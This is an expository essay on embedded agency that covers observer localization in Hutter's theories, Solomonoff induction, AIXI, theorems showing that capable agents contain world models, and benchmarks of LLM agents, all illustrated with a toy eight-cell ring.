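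Each step left a question unanswered, such as why we live on this planet and not another. Until recently the larger theories predicted so much more that the loss hardly mattered. But Hutter argued that if theories keep expanding, they eventually predict less, and in the limit nothing. For example, a theory that universes exist with all kinds of physical constants explains why some universe has ours, but it doesn't tell a physicist what value she will measure next.

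His extreme case is a string of digits. Write the whole numbers in binary, one after another:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 1000 …

The decimal version is called Champernowne's number. A very short program prints the string, and every finite sequence of 0s and 1s appears in it somewhere. If a finite string of bits recorded our universe's complete history, that recording would appear in the output too, and in that sense the program describes the universe perfectly.

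It predicts nothing, because every sequence of a given length occurs equally often in the long run. Suppose an observer has seen k bits. Those bits followed by 0 and those bits followed by 1 are both sequences of k + 1 bits, so each occurs with frequency 1/2^(k+1). Whatever she has seen, the next bit is as likely to be 0 as 1.

She could predict if she knew where in the string she was, but finding out would take as much information as writing down the answer. The ring's history from time 0 to time 3 is 32 bits long and begins with a 1, so it is a binary number and appears in the list. To tell a friend which number to look at, she would have to send the number, which is the history. Hutter called this kind of theory "rather a theory of nothing than a theory of everything".

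### Adding the observer to the theory

Hutter's remedy was to require a theory to describe the observer too. A complete theory, in his sense, specifies the initial conditions, the law, the observer's location, any random noise, and what the observer can perceive. He called such a theory subjective because two observers in the same universe need different ones.

In the formal version, a program q prints the history of the universe and a second program, s, reads that history and prints what one observer sees. Hutter avoided the question of what counts as a human experience by imagining a video camera, so s prints the camera's file. The pair (q, s) has to reproduce everything the observer has seen so far. Among the pairs that do, Hutter would choose the one with the smallest total

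Length(q) + Length(s)

and forecast by letting both programs run on. Without s, the Champernowne program would easily win. With s, it loses, because s has to contain a recording of the universe.

Moving bits from q to s does not shorten the total. A program that runs the ring's rule from all 256 possible starting states can omit the eight bits that specify the actual one, but an observer then needs eight bits to specify which of the 256 rings is hers. The same is true of a "universal" theory on which every computable universe exists. If physicists find a program q for our universe, then under the universal theory we still need q to specify which universe is ours, so the total is slightly longer than q alone.

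The rule also applies to the old dispute between the geocentric and heliocentric models. Someone on Earth who uses the heliocentric model has to convert its planetary positions into directions in the sky, which makes her s longer. If both models fitted the data perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better only if it shortened q by more than it lengthened s.

Hutter estimated how much information it takes to specify a location within our universe. He assumed there have been about 3 × 10^22 stars, and imagined sorting them by creation date and giving the Sun's number in the list.

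| To locate | Among | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 3 × 10^22 stars | 75 |
| The Earth | 8 planets | 3 |
| One person | 7 billion people | 33 |

The total is 111 bits, about as much as fourteen typed characters. For comparison, he guessed that a program for the standard model of particle physics with gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, which is still 16,000 bits. On these figures, removing humanity from the centre of the universe made the description only slightly longer.

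The 111 bits do not include instructions for recognizing stars, planets or people in q's output, which is a record of particles or fields with no such labels. A program needs to be able to find the stars before it can use a number in a list of them, and the instructions for this may take far more than 111 bits. Hutter's alternative is to give the observer's coordinates in space and time, which requires no definition of a star. Coordinates within the visible universe, to the nearest metre and second, take roughly 330 bits.

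### The cost of location in Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction makes predictions by considering every program whose output begins with the data seen so far. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. The forecast is the weighted average of what the programs print next. No computer can carry this out in full, but researchers use it as a standard for ideal prediction.

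The data are one observer's observations, so a program that prints only the history of her universe doesn't qualify. A program that models her world has to generate it, locate her, and translate what happens there into the form she receives. On the ring, the translation is short because the program only has to print three neighbouring cells at each step. For a camera in a simulated universe, the program would have to find the charges in a memory chip and turn them into the right 0s and 1s. Hutter gave no figure for the length of the translation, which could well be longer than the part that locates her.

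These lengths decide whether the method models the world. An observer at cell 1 of the ring reads 101, 001, 111 and then 000 forever. A program that models the ring needs eight bits for the starting state and three for her position, plus the rule and an instruction to print three cells. A program that stores the first three readings needs nine bits and an instruction to print 0s afterwards. The second program is shorter, so it gets more weight, although it contains no ring. In a world where the readings never settled into a simple pattern, the stored readings would grow with every observation while the location stayed the same length, so a program that generates the world could eventually be shorter.

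They also affect which worlds get the most weight. Suppose a world has N places, each taking log₂ N bits to specify, and that an observer's data fit m of them. Adding up the weights gives

2^(−Length(q)) × m/N

to within a constant factor for the translation. So a bigger world isn't penalized for its size as such, but only if the data fit a smaller share of its places. The reading 101 fits two of the eight places on the ring at time 0, which cuts the weight to a quarter.

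Hutter's rule of choosing the single shortest pair can go wrong here. If "cell 1" has a shorter description than "cell 4", the rule selects cell 1 and forecasts 001 without indicating any uncertainty. Hutter recommended keeping all the theories that fit and weighting them by length to avoid such errors. He also proved that the simplest universe consistent with the past is the most probable, assuming we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program. But he simplified the proof by considering only observers who see their whole universe and so have no location to find.

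Even with weights, places with shorter descriptions count for more. Some people accept this as the right way to assign probabilities to being one observer rather than another. *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) combines the universal distribution, which gives a string the probability that a random program prints it, with the assumption that one should reason as if selected at random. *Summary of UDASSA* traces the ideas to Wei Dai, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Max Tegmark, among others.

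But description lengths depend on the programming language. Renumbering the ring's cells could give cell 4 a shorter description than cell 1. With enough data, such differences usually stop affecting predictions. The observer who has read only 101 has too little data for that, so the choice of numbering would determine what she expects to see.

### Finding oneself in the model

An observer can look for herself in a model by comparing it with what she sees, as Lingens did. On Hutter's figures, locating one person takes only 111 bits, and a photograph contains far more than that, so it would usually be enough to single out one place. Storing the location takes very little memory, but finding it by checking 2^111 places at a billion a second would take about 80 million billion years. She could narrow the search by looking for galaxies like hers and then for stars like hers, but she would first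 have to generate the history of those galaxies and stars.

The asker can also locate herself by acting. For example, if she sees a crowd on a shop's security screen and can't tell which figure she is, she can wave and look for the figure that waves. This works unless someone else on the screen waves at the same moment or copies her.

An agent that knows its own program can also search the model for something running that program. If the model contains the program in the same form, a step-by-step comparison can find it. But a physical machine might run a rewritten version that behaves identically, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. Even a match shows only that the agent's program is running at that place, and it may be running elsewhere too.

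Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention an extreme proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. Wyeth and Hutter think the proposal captures all the problems of being embedded but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

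### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, applies Solomonoff's method to choosing actions. It considers all computable environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans for the highest expected reward. Like Alexei with his video game, AIXI treats its own choices as coming from outside the environment, so it has no reason to look for itself there.

Wyeth and Hutter examined a version called joint AIXI, which treats actions and observations as one sequence and predicts both with the universal distribution. They tested it on about the simplest environment possible, in which each observation repeats the agent's last action. They proved that the predictor never settles on this rule for some infinite sequences of actions, because its predictions fall short of certainty by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

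One simple repair is to rescale the probabilities that the universal distribution gives to the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1. They can add up to less because some programs stop printing. With this change, the predictor learns every deterministic environment of the kind Wyeth and Hutter considered, whatever the actions. Nobody knows whether it also works when the environment involves chance. The failure may never arise in practice, because no algorithm can produce the troublesome sequences of actions and joint AIXI might never choose them.

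Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers, so none of its hypotheses correctly describes a world that contains it. Researchers at MIRI had addressed this problem with a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. An agent that uses one can include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach but consider its assumption of unlimited computation a serious limitation.

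*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that learn about themselves and their surroundings together. The agent assigns weights to "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions and observations. If the true universe has a positive weight, a condition called a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities. The paper constructs a class of hypotheses that meets this condition, using reflective oracles and a new alternative to them.

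In this theory, an agent's own actions are evidence about what other agents will do. A universe with two similar agents can have a shorter description than one with two dissimilar agents, because the same code can describe both. An agent that favours short descriptions will therefore expect similar agents to act as it does. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical copies each choose whether to cooperate, and both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Meulemans and colleagues' agent expects its copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates.

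An agent in this theory could know exactly what it will do and see next without knowing where it is on a map. Each of the theory's universes describes the actions and observations of one chosen agent, the "ego-agent", even if many other agents live there. A world with a thousand agents would therefore appear as a thousand universes, one from each point of view. Because every hypothesis already comes with a viewpoint, the agent never has to find itself in a description of the whole world.

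### Exact copies

At time 1 the ring is 00110011, which is 0011 repeated. An observer who arrives then reads 110 whether she is centred on cell 3 or cell 7, and in either place she will read 111 next and 000 at every step after that. Experiments can't tell her which cell she is at. Turning the ring by four places moves cell 3 to cell 7 and leaves the pattern unchanged, so anything she does at one cell has the same effects around her as it would at the other. An observer who was there at time 0 can tell, because she remembers reading 110 if she is at cell 3 and 001 if she is at cell 7.

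Someone who only wants to predict her own readings has no use for this missing bit. She needs it if something outside the pattern depends on it, for example if a friend has promised to meet her at cell 3.

Copies are more troublesome if they see the same things now but will see different things later. Adam Elga's principle of indifference gives equal probability to each situation that a person can't tell apart from her own. Under this principle, the observer who reads 101 at time 0 would give probability one-half to each of cells 1 and 4. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) considers a person, Freya, who is copied. It proposes instead that her chance of finding herself with a given future depends on how far that future can be compressed, given her past. Two equally long futures unrelated to her past get roughly equal probability, which agrees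 with Elga in some special cases. Otherwise the more regular future gets the higher probability.

The two rules give different answers about Boltzmann brains, which are brains with false memories that form by chance in a universe that lasts long enough. If they far outnumber ordinary people and every observer counts equally, you are probably one, and your orderly surroundings are probably about to dissolve. The paper on Freya uses this case to show that the argument depends on the choice of self-location measure. *Law without law* (2017) also addresses Boltzmann brains, by applying Solomonoff induction to every situation in which someone might ask "what will I see next?" On its account, someone whose past observations fit the laws of physics should bet that future ones will too.

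No rule for assigning probabilities to one's own location is generally accepted. In *The Epistemological Mystique of Self-Locating Belief*, Bostrom tried three ways of doing so and found that each had paradoxical results.

Probabilities may not be enough for making decisions either. Dai (2002) described two copies of one person, A and B, who each choose option 1 or option 2. If A chooses 1, the person wins a good television, otherwise a worse one. If B chooses 1, the person wins a stereo, otherwise a good television. If she could have only one prize, she would prefer even the worse television to a stereo, but she would most like one television and one stereo. A copy who gives herself an even chance of being A or B, and considers only her own prize, may choose option 2. If both do this, the person ends up with two televisions. Dai concluded that assigning probabilities is not enough because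 the copies' decisions interact, so the copies have to consider them together.

### Is position part of a model of the world?

The best argument for counting self-location as part of modelling the world is that we test every theory against somebody's observations. The Champernowne program is consistent with anything anyone could see, and we can identify its flaw only by counting the bits needed to locate the observer in its output. Hutter (2011), in *Observer localization in multiverse theories*, called adding the observer both necessary and sufficient to avoid theories of nothing. On this view, someone who can't say which observations a theory predicts for her doesn't yet have a theory of her world.

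On the other hand, observers at cells 1 and 4 can share one printout of the ring's history and agree about everything on it. It would be odd to say they had different models of the ring just because they were looking at different parts. An observer's position in time also changes at every step, while the history on the paper stays the same. Hutter's notation, which separates objective knowledge, q, from subjective knowledge, s, supports this view.

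The program can include the asker's position. The observer at cell 1 can list the starting state from her own cell onwards, as 01101001, with the convention that the first cell is always hers. The observer at cell 4 would write 01001011. Each program is as long as the original, and each observer can now predict what she will see without a separate note of her position. But neither can use the other's program without first working out how far apart they are, and each has to renumber the cells whenever she moves. Each also has to remember the convention, which is a belief about herself that isn't encoded in the 0s and 1s.

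So a perfect description of a world leaves something out, as Lewis said, without being a defective model of that world. "What will cell 1 hold at time 1?" and "What will I see next?" belong to different query classes. The program answers the first for anyone who can run it. To answer the second, a user has to turn "I" into a cell number and "next" into a time. This conversion is part of encoding the question, and the memory and time it uses count towards the resource bound.

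## Which of these questions does an embedded agent need answered?

An embedded agent can't answer every question about its world, because it is only a small part of that world. It needs a map that leaves most things out, as a courier needs a map of the city's streets but not its drains. How much it can leave out depends on what it has to do.

### What a small map has to keep

Some researchers in agent foundations think that most problems of embedded agency are problems of abstraction. Abstraction means discarding information about something while keeping enough to answer certain questions about it reliably. A railway timetable leaves out the engines and the scenery but still lets a passenger work out when she will reach York. A small map could hold a whole world only if that world were unusually regular, such as a million-cell ring that starts empty. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist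 Agents* (2026) likewise holds that a world model need not capture every aspect of an agent's environment.

On this view, a theory of abstraction would have to solve several problems about queries and maps:

- given the way someone makes maps, work out which queries those maps answer reliably;
- translate a query about the world into a query about the map, and translate the answer back;
- given a world, find the query classes that a much smaller map could answer;
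- given a world and a query class, make a map that discards as much as possible and still answers the queries;
- given a map and the queries it answers, work out which worlds it could be a map of;
- combine several maps that answer different queries without contradiction.

To plan, an agent needs a map that meets three further requirements. The map has to be causal, so that the agent can change something on it and see what follows. Changes on the map have to correspond to changes in the world. The agent has to recognize which parts of the map stand for its own computations and actions. An agent that acts on cell 3 of the ring at odd-numbered times therefore can't plan with the coarse-graining that keeps only even-numbered cells at even-numbered times.

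People who work on embedded agency often call "What would happen if I did this?" a counterfactual, because the agent will do only one of the things it considers. In Pearl's hierarchy, the question is an intervention query, because it is about a future action and doesn't take a known outcome as evidence. So planning, as described here, uses interventions, some prediction and a limited kind of self-location.

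These requirements come from thinking about what planning involves, but an agent can succeed without planning, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room warm. Several theorems instead assume that an agent succeeds and derive what it must have learned.

### Coping with changes to the world

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem proves much less than their claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and that the response could be the same in every state. For example, if the best policy for a greenhouse were to leave the heater on, a heater that is always on would be such a regulator.

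Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result about agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. They measure performance by regret, which is how far an agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. Their agent makes a single decision after observing some of the environment's variables. The decision affects the agent's utility but not the environment, and the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. The environment changes through interventions on its variables, or through a random choice among such interventions with stated probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

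In almost all environments, if the agent chooses optimally after every change of this kind, its choices determine the complete causal diagram and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its utility. One exception is an environment in which some variable affects the spread of the outcomes but not their average, so it never changes the best decision.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a ship's captain, who can't see any instruments, has to sail or stay in port. She scores 1 for sailing in calm weather or staying in port during a storm, and 0 otherwise. We tell her that someone has forced the air pressure low with probability q, and otherwise has prevented any storm. The chance of a storm is then

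q × P(storm | do(low pressure))

The captain should stay in port once this exceeds one-half. If she switches at q = 0.625, she is acting on a storm probability of 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. For a probability below one-half, the same method works with a forced storm instead of a prevented one. If she switches at the same point whether someone pushes the barometer's needle up or down, the needle doesn't cause storms. We can learn this from her decisions without asking her about the weather.

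When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the diagram may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that someone with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret decisions after any such change. Their example of an agent that needs this ability is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. She must know how that treatment affects the diseases and symptoms she will see, because she can't learn this by making random decisions.

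So training can't produce this robustness if the data fit more than one causal structure, as they did for the passer-by who only watched the two lamps.

However, the theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned less. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, which excludes most of what an embedded agent does. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop this assumption. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

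### Pursuing many goals in one world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) considers an agent whose environment stays the same while its goals vary. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given the goal and everything that has happened so far.

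They assumed that the agent sees the complete state and that its policy involves no chance. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another, with

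|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if an action works with probability 0.2 and an agent has δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.084 of the true probability at a depth of 51, and within 0.0084 at a depth of 5,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it comes within a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on very long tasks. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound at a depth of 51 is more than six times the probability, so the agent may know nothing about that transition.

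The proof turns questions about probability into choices between goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. Before pulling the lever ten times, the agent must press either a red button, to succeed if the door opens at most r times, or a green button, to succeed if it opens more than r times. An optimal agent presses green when r is 6 or less and red when r is 7 or more, because the median number of openings is 7. We can infer from the switch at 7 that the probability is about 0.7. More pulls give a finer estimate.

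Agents that care only about the next state need to know much less. Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic and proved that even an optimal myopic agent's policy puts no useful bounds on any transition probability. To get outside in one step, an agent still needs to know which intervention is better, such as that the left door is more likely to work than the right one, but it doesn't need to know how likely either is to work.

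The extraction method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Two papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of test goals, and allows it to choose at random. The argument depends on how much success the agent loses by choosing the worse of two options. If one option succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, always choosing the worse one loses 75 per cent of the achievable success. An agent that loses only 3 per cent must therefore choose the worse option at most 4 per cent of the time. But between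 options that succeed 51 and 49 per cent of the time, even an agent that always chooses wrongly loses only about 4 per cent, so we can learn little from these choices.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allows the agent to choose randomly, provided that its failure rate is below one-half. An agent that tossed a coin between the red and green buttons would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and we would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomize. Suppose a lever works with probability 0.3 and we offer the agent a choice between one success and several failures in a row. An optimal agent prefers three failures (probability 0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures (probability 0.240). From these two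 choices, we can work out that the lever's probability of working is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose each state records both the air pressure and the reading on a barometer. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how its actions change the probability of each combination of pressure and reading in the next state. It doesn't need to know whether the pressure sets the reading or the reverse, since both could produce the same probabilities. It would need to know this if someone broke the barometer.

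### In what sense does the agent contain a model?

These theorems concern what we could work out from an agent's policy. Richens and colleagues make clear that they have shown that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent might be an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history. We could extract the world's probabilities from such a table, even though nothing in it makes predictions.

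The extraction procedure is the same for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, and it gets information about the environment only from the agent's policy. So the facts it recovers must come from the agent. Researchers who train a separate program to find a model in a network's internal activity can't be sure that the facts come from the network rather than from the program.

The procedure can be very slow. Suppose an agent in the eight-cell ring can flip one cell or do nothing, so it has nine actions in each of 256 states. That makes 589,824 combinations of a state, an action and a possible next state. With 50 test goals for each combination, an inspector who assumed nothing about the ring's law would have to ask about 29 million questions. With 300 cells, no computer could get through the questions. An inspector who knew that every cell follows the same rule, based on its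 two neighbours, would have to learn only the four entries of that rule.

An agent could therefore contain a model in the theorem's sense without meeting a criterion that limits time and memory. The theorems also don't limit how much computing the agent itself can do. They show what information a competent agent must have, but not whether a machine small enough to fit in the world could use that information before its deadlines.

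### Hidden states, memory and position

An embedded agent rarely sees the whole state of its world. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents with partial observations, even in worlds where every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals concern the real states, not what the agent observes. After pressing the red or green button, the agent can wander at random until it has pulled the lever enough times, since there is no penalty for taking too long, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out. Only its choice of button requires knowledge of the lever's probability.

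The result shows what such an agent would have to know, but not how it could have learned it. Cifuentes points out that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world if we state the goals in terms of observations. For example, in a world where everything looks the same, any behaviour leads to the same observations.

Nayebi instead asks agents to bet on what they will observe after a given sequence of actions. Different hidden states can produce identical observations, so doing well at these bets doesn't reveal the hidden mechanism. But if two histories imply clearly different odds for some bet, a successful agent's memory has to distinguish them. Earlier results showed that an agent can act optimally by keeping a belief state. Nayebi's result gives a reason why a successful agent must keep something like one, although only for distinctions that its tasks test.

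Yamin and colleagues proved a similar result for an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. Suppose a driver is certain to reach a junction that looks the same in France and Britain, where driving on the correct side is worth 100 points more than driving on the wrong side. In each country, her policy scores within 5 points of the best possible, with no discount for delay. The distribution of her memory states at the junction must then differ between the countries by a total variation distance of at least 0.9, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the two countries were equally likely, someone who could read her memory at the junction could name the correct country at least 95 per cent of the time.

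Her memory doesn't have to distinguish countries that call for the same driving, or contain a model of how traffic behaves in each country. To recover such a model, Yamin and colleagues also had to assume that her memory contains enough information to estimate the value of each action for a set of additional goals, each of which tests a prediction about the next state.

The same reasoning covers some questions of self-location. An observer who reads 101 on the ring at time 0 could be at cell 1 or cell 4. Suppose she has to send a signal at time 3, and the right signal is different at the two cells. At time 3 she reads 000 at either cell. She could have told which cell she was at from her reading at time 1, so to signal correctly she must remember what she learned then. Memory could not help if she had to signal at time 0, because her past would be the same at both cells. She would not need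 to know her location if the right signal were the same at both.

These theorems all assume that actions and observations pass through fixed channels, like Alexei's controller and screen. An embedded agent has to work out which parts of the world its decisions control. Because the theorems assume that problem is already solved, none of them shows that an agent has to locate itself in its model of the world.

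### How much less one goal needs

Other results suggest that an agent can do well with a model that is wrong about most things. Many planning methods score an action a in state s by adding its immediate reward, r, to the expected value of the states it might lead to:

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here γ is the discount factor and v(s′) is the value of the next state. A model is value equivalent to the world for a set of goals if it gives the same scores as the world for those goals, whatever else it gets wrong. A planner that uses the model will then make the same choices as one that uses the world's true probabilities.

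For example, suppose a walker who drives to the hills will find dry weather with probability 0.5, rain with probability 0.3 and snow with probability 0.2. If she cares only about staying dry, a forecast that gives dry weather and rain a probability of 0.5 each is as useful to her as the true probabilities. The forecast wrongly rules out snow, but none of her decisions depends on whether it rains or snows.

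Kim lists EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 alongside MuZero as systems that keep only the information they need to compute such values. Kim argues that an internal state isn't better just because it preserves more information, since a system with limited capacity may use that capacity on details that don't affect its actions.

Similarly, an agent's summary of its past is an information state if it is enough to predict the reward for each action and how the summary itself will change. It doesn't have to predict observations. A robot that delivers parcels can forget the posters it passes, even though it will see them again.

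An approximate information state makes these predictions with small errors. Suppose its error in predicting a reward is at most ε, and its error in the expected value of the next summary is at most η. Each step adds at most ε + γη to the error, and discounting reduces the contribution of later steps, so the total error in its estimate of the best achievable value is at most

(ε + γη) / (1 − γ)

An agent that plans with the summary loses at most twice this amount. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.95 and both errors are 0.01, it loses at most 0.78 out of a possible total of 20.

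These results are consistent with the theorem that general agents must have accurate models, because the results and the theorem apply to different sets of goals. If the walker takes up skiing, she needs the probabilities of both snow and dry weather. The probability of rain then follows, because the three add up to 1. In a world with N possible next states, N − 1 suitably different goals (255 for 256 states) are enough to determine all the probabilities for an action.

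The variety of the goals matters more than their number. The walker could have a thousand plans and still safely confuse rain with snow if they all depended only on dry weather. Richens and colleagues' goals can name any state and require the agent to reach it a certain number of times, so the agent can't safely ignore any distinction between states. An embedded agent with a narrow range of goals may need very few of these distinctions, but it is also less prepared if its goals change.

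### Does acting well require counterfactuals?

An agent that only watches its world can easily choose the wrong action. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient has an age score U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to patients with scores of 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover on treatment 0 if U is below 0.4 and on treatment 1 if U is below 0.4 − η, where η is a fixed number between 0 and 0.4, set here to 0.2.

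| Treatment | Recovery rate among patients who receive it | Recovery rate if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 20% |

Treatment 1 looks better only because the doctors give treatment 0 to the patients who won't recover on either. To choose well, an agent needs the answer to an intervention query, which is in the last column. This leaves open whether it ever also needs to know what would have happened to a particular patient on the other treatment.

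There is a general reason to think an embedded agent doesn't need answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose two worlds agree on the probability of everything that could follow from any sequence of actions, but disagree about counterfactuals. Any policy will then produce each possible history with the same probability in both worlds. If a goal concerns only what actually happens, the policy has the same chance of achieving it in both, so knowing which world it is in could not help the agent. Nayebi's results fit this argument. They show that an agent must learn approximately what its actions would do in order to perform well, but that in general even a perfect agent's policy doesn't determine the answers to counterfactual questions.

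Blame is the most obvious exception. Suppose a patient in a randomized trial receives treatment 1 and doesn't recover. In Park and Lee's clinic, her score must be 0.2 or more, and she would have recovered on treatment 0 if her score was below 0.4. The chance that treatment 0 would have saved her is therefore 0.2/0.8, or one-quarter. But the trial's results would be the same if treatment 1 cured only patients with scores of 0.8 or more, and then the chance would be 0.4/0.8, or one-half. A court can't determine from the trial which figure is right, but treatment 0 is the better choice for the next patient in either case.

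So someone needs a counterfactual to decide what the patient's family is owed, but not to decide how to treat the next patient. An agent that only wants to avoid a fine needs to predict how the court will rule, which may not require knowing whether the court is right. But if the agent wants to avoid harming anyone who would otherwise have been well, its goal contains a counterfactual, so it must answer one. The same is true of a robot that must reject any plan that would too often have done worse than its old plan in the same circumstances.

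A second argument is that counterfactuals let an agent learn from a single episode. A cook who burns a cake at 220 degrees may conclude that it would have been fine at 180, and use the lower temperature next time. But she could reach the same decision by treating the burnt cake as evidence about how her oven heats, and using what she knows about the oven to predict what 180 degrees will do tomorrow. The counterfactual adds something only if it depends on that day's particular circumstances, such as a faulty thermostat. Finding a fault that lasts is state estimation, and a fault that has gone won't affect tomorrow's cake.

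In principle, an agent can learn from one episode by updating its beliefs about the world's law and present state. In practice, it may lack the computing power to consider every possible law, and asking what would have worked last time may be a useful shortcut. That makes counterfactual reasoning a good method for some agents, but it doesn't show that all agents need it.

The argument from decision problems is harder to dismiss. Suppose a doctor notices something about each patient that she can't put into words, and it influences which of two drugs she is inclined to prescribe. In a randomized trial, each drug cures half of all patients. But each cures only 20 per cent of the patients to whom she is inclined to give it, and 80 per cent of the others. She should prescribe the drug she is not inclined to prescribe, but she can't learn this from the trial's averages.

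She needs to know how patients she would normally give one drug do on the other. This has the form of a counterfactual, P(y₂ | x = 1), where x = 1 means that she would normally give the first drug and y₂ is the result of giving the second. She can still find it by experiment if she writes down her inclination first and then tosses a coin to choose the drug. Treating her inclination as a separate variable makes the query an ordinary intervention conditional on an observation. Park and Lee study how to choose among actions of this kind when the experimenter can carry them out. They warn that a counterfactual can be mathematically precise even when no experiment can measure it.

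A puzzle called counterfactual mugging raises a different difficulty. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. The coin has landed tails. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance can work this out with intervention queries alone. It is disputed whether an agent that already knows the result should still care about the heads case, and a better model of the world won't settle that.

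Given these cases, agents whose goals refer to counterfactuals need counterfactual questions answered, but most other agents do not. More agents need answers about interventions, because every agent that chooses between actions for their effects relies on some information about what those actions do.

### Testing the abilities separately

Even if competence requires a model, giving an agent a good model may not be enough to make it competent. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) tests this with agents built from language models. In ALFWorld they carry out household tasks in a simulated home, and in τ-bench they deal with customers of a shop or an airline. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

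| Agent's world model | ALFWorld | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.79 | 38.10 | 18.19 |
| Sequence model | 37.31 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| True causal structure | 42.54 | 52.38 | 23.81 |
| CausalCompose | 49.55 | 54.86 | 39.05 |

An agent given the true causal structure completed only one more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks than an agent with no world model. CausalCompose, the paper's method, recovers causal structure and combines it into predictions that the agent can use, and it did better in all three settings. In both τ-bench settings, an agent with a causal model that it couldn't use to predict the effects of interventions did worse than an agent with none, scoring 23.81 per cent for the shop and 13.66 per cent for the airline.

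These results are consistent with Richens and Everitt's proof that a causal model is enough to find good decisions. The proof concerns what someone could work out from the model, while these agents had to do so with a particular language model in a limited time. For the airline, the sequence model did better than the true causal structure. An embedded agent therefore needs correct information in a form that suits the queries it will ask.

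A test that measures only success at tasks can't tell us whether a failure came from a missing model or from an agent's inability to use one. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) proposes a framework called WorldTest that uses several kinds of question about the same environment. An agent first explores without knowing the details of the tests to come. AutumnBench, the first set of tests built on this framework, then sets three kinds of challenge:

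- In masked frame prediction, the agent sees a recording with parts hidden and chooses the missing content of the last frame from six options.
- In planning, it has to bring the environment to a goal state.
- In change detection, it interacts with a version of the environment in which one rule changes partway through. It scores 1 for reporting the change at the right step, part of a point for reporting it late and nothing for naming a step before the change.

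Masked prediction combines state estimation with prediction, since the agent may have to infer hidden content from what it can see before and after. Planning requires predicting the effects of interventions. To detect a change, an agent needs to know the old law well enough to notice when it no longer holds. None of these tasks requires the agent to work out what would have happened in a past episode.

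The ring shows how an agent could pass one of these tests and fail another. From time 3 the ring is empty, so an agent that always answers "0" would score perfectly on masked prediction. If the rule then changes from XOR to OR, under which a cell becomes 1 if either neighbour holds 1, an agent that only watches will never detect the change, because an empty ring stays empty under both rules. To detect it, the agent has to set two cells to 1, two places apart, and look at the cell between them one step later, which will hold 0 under XOR and 1 under OR.
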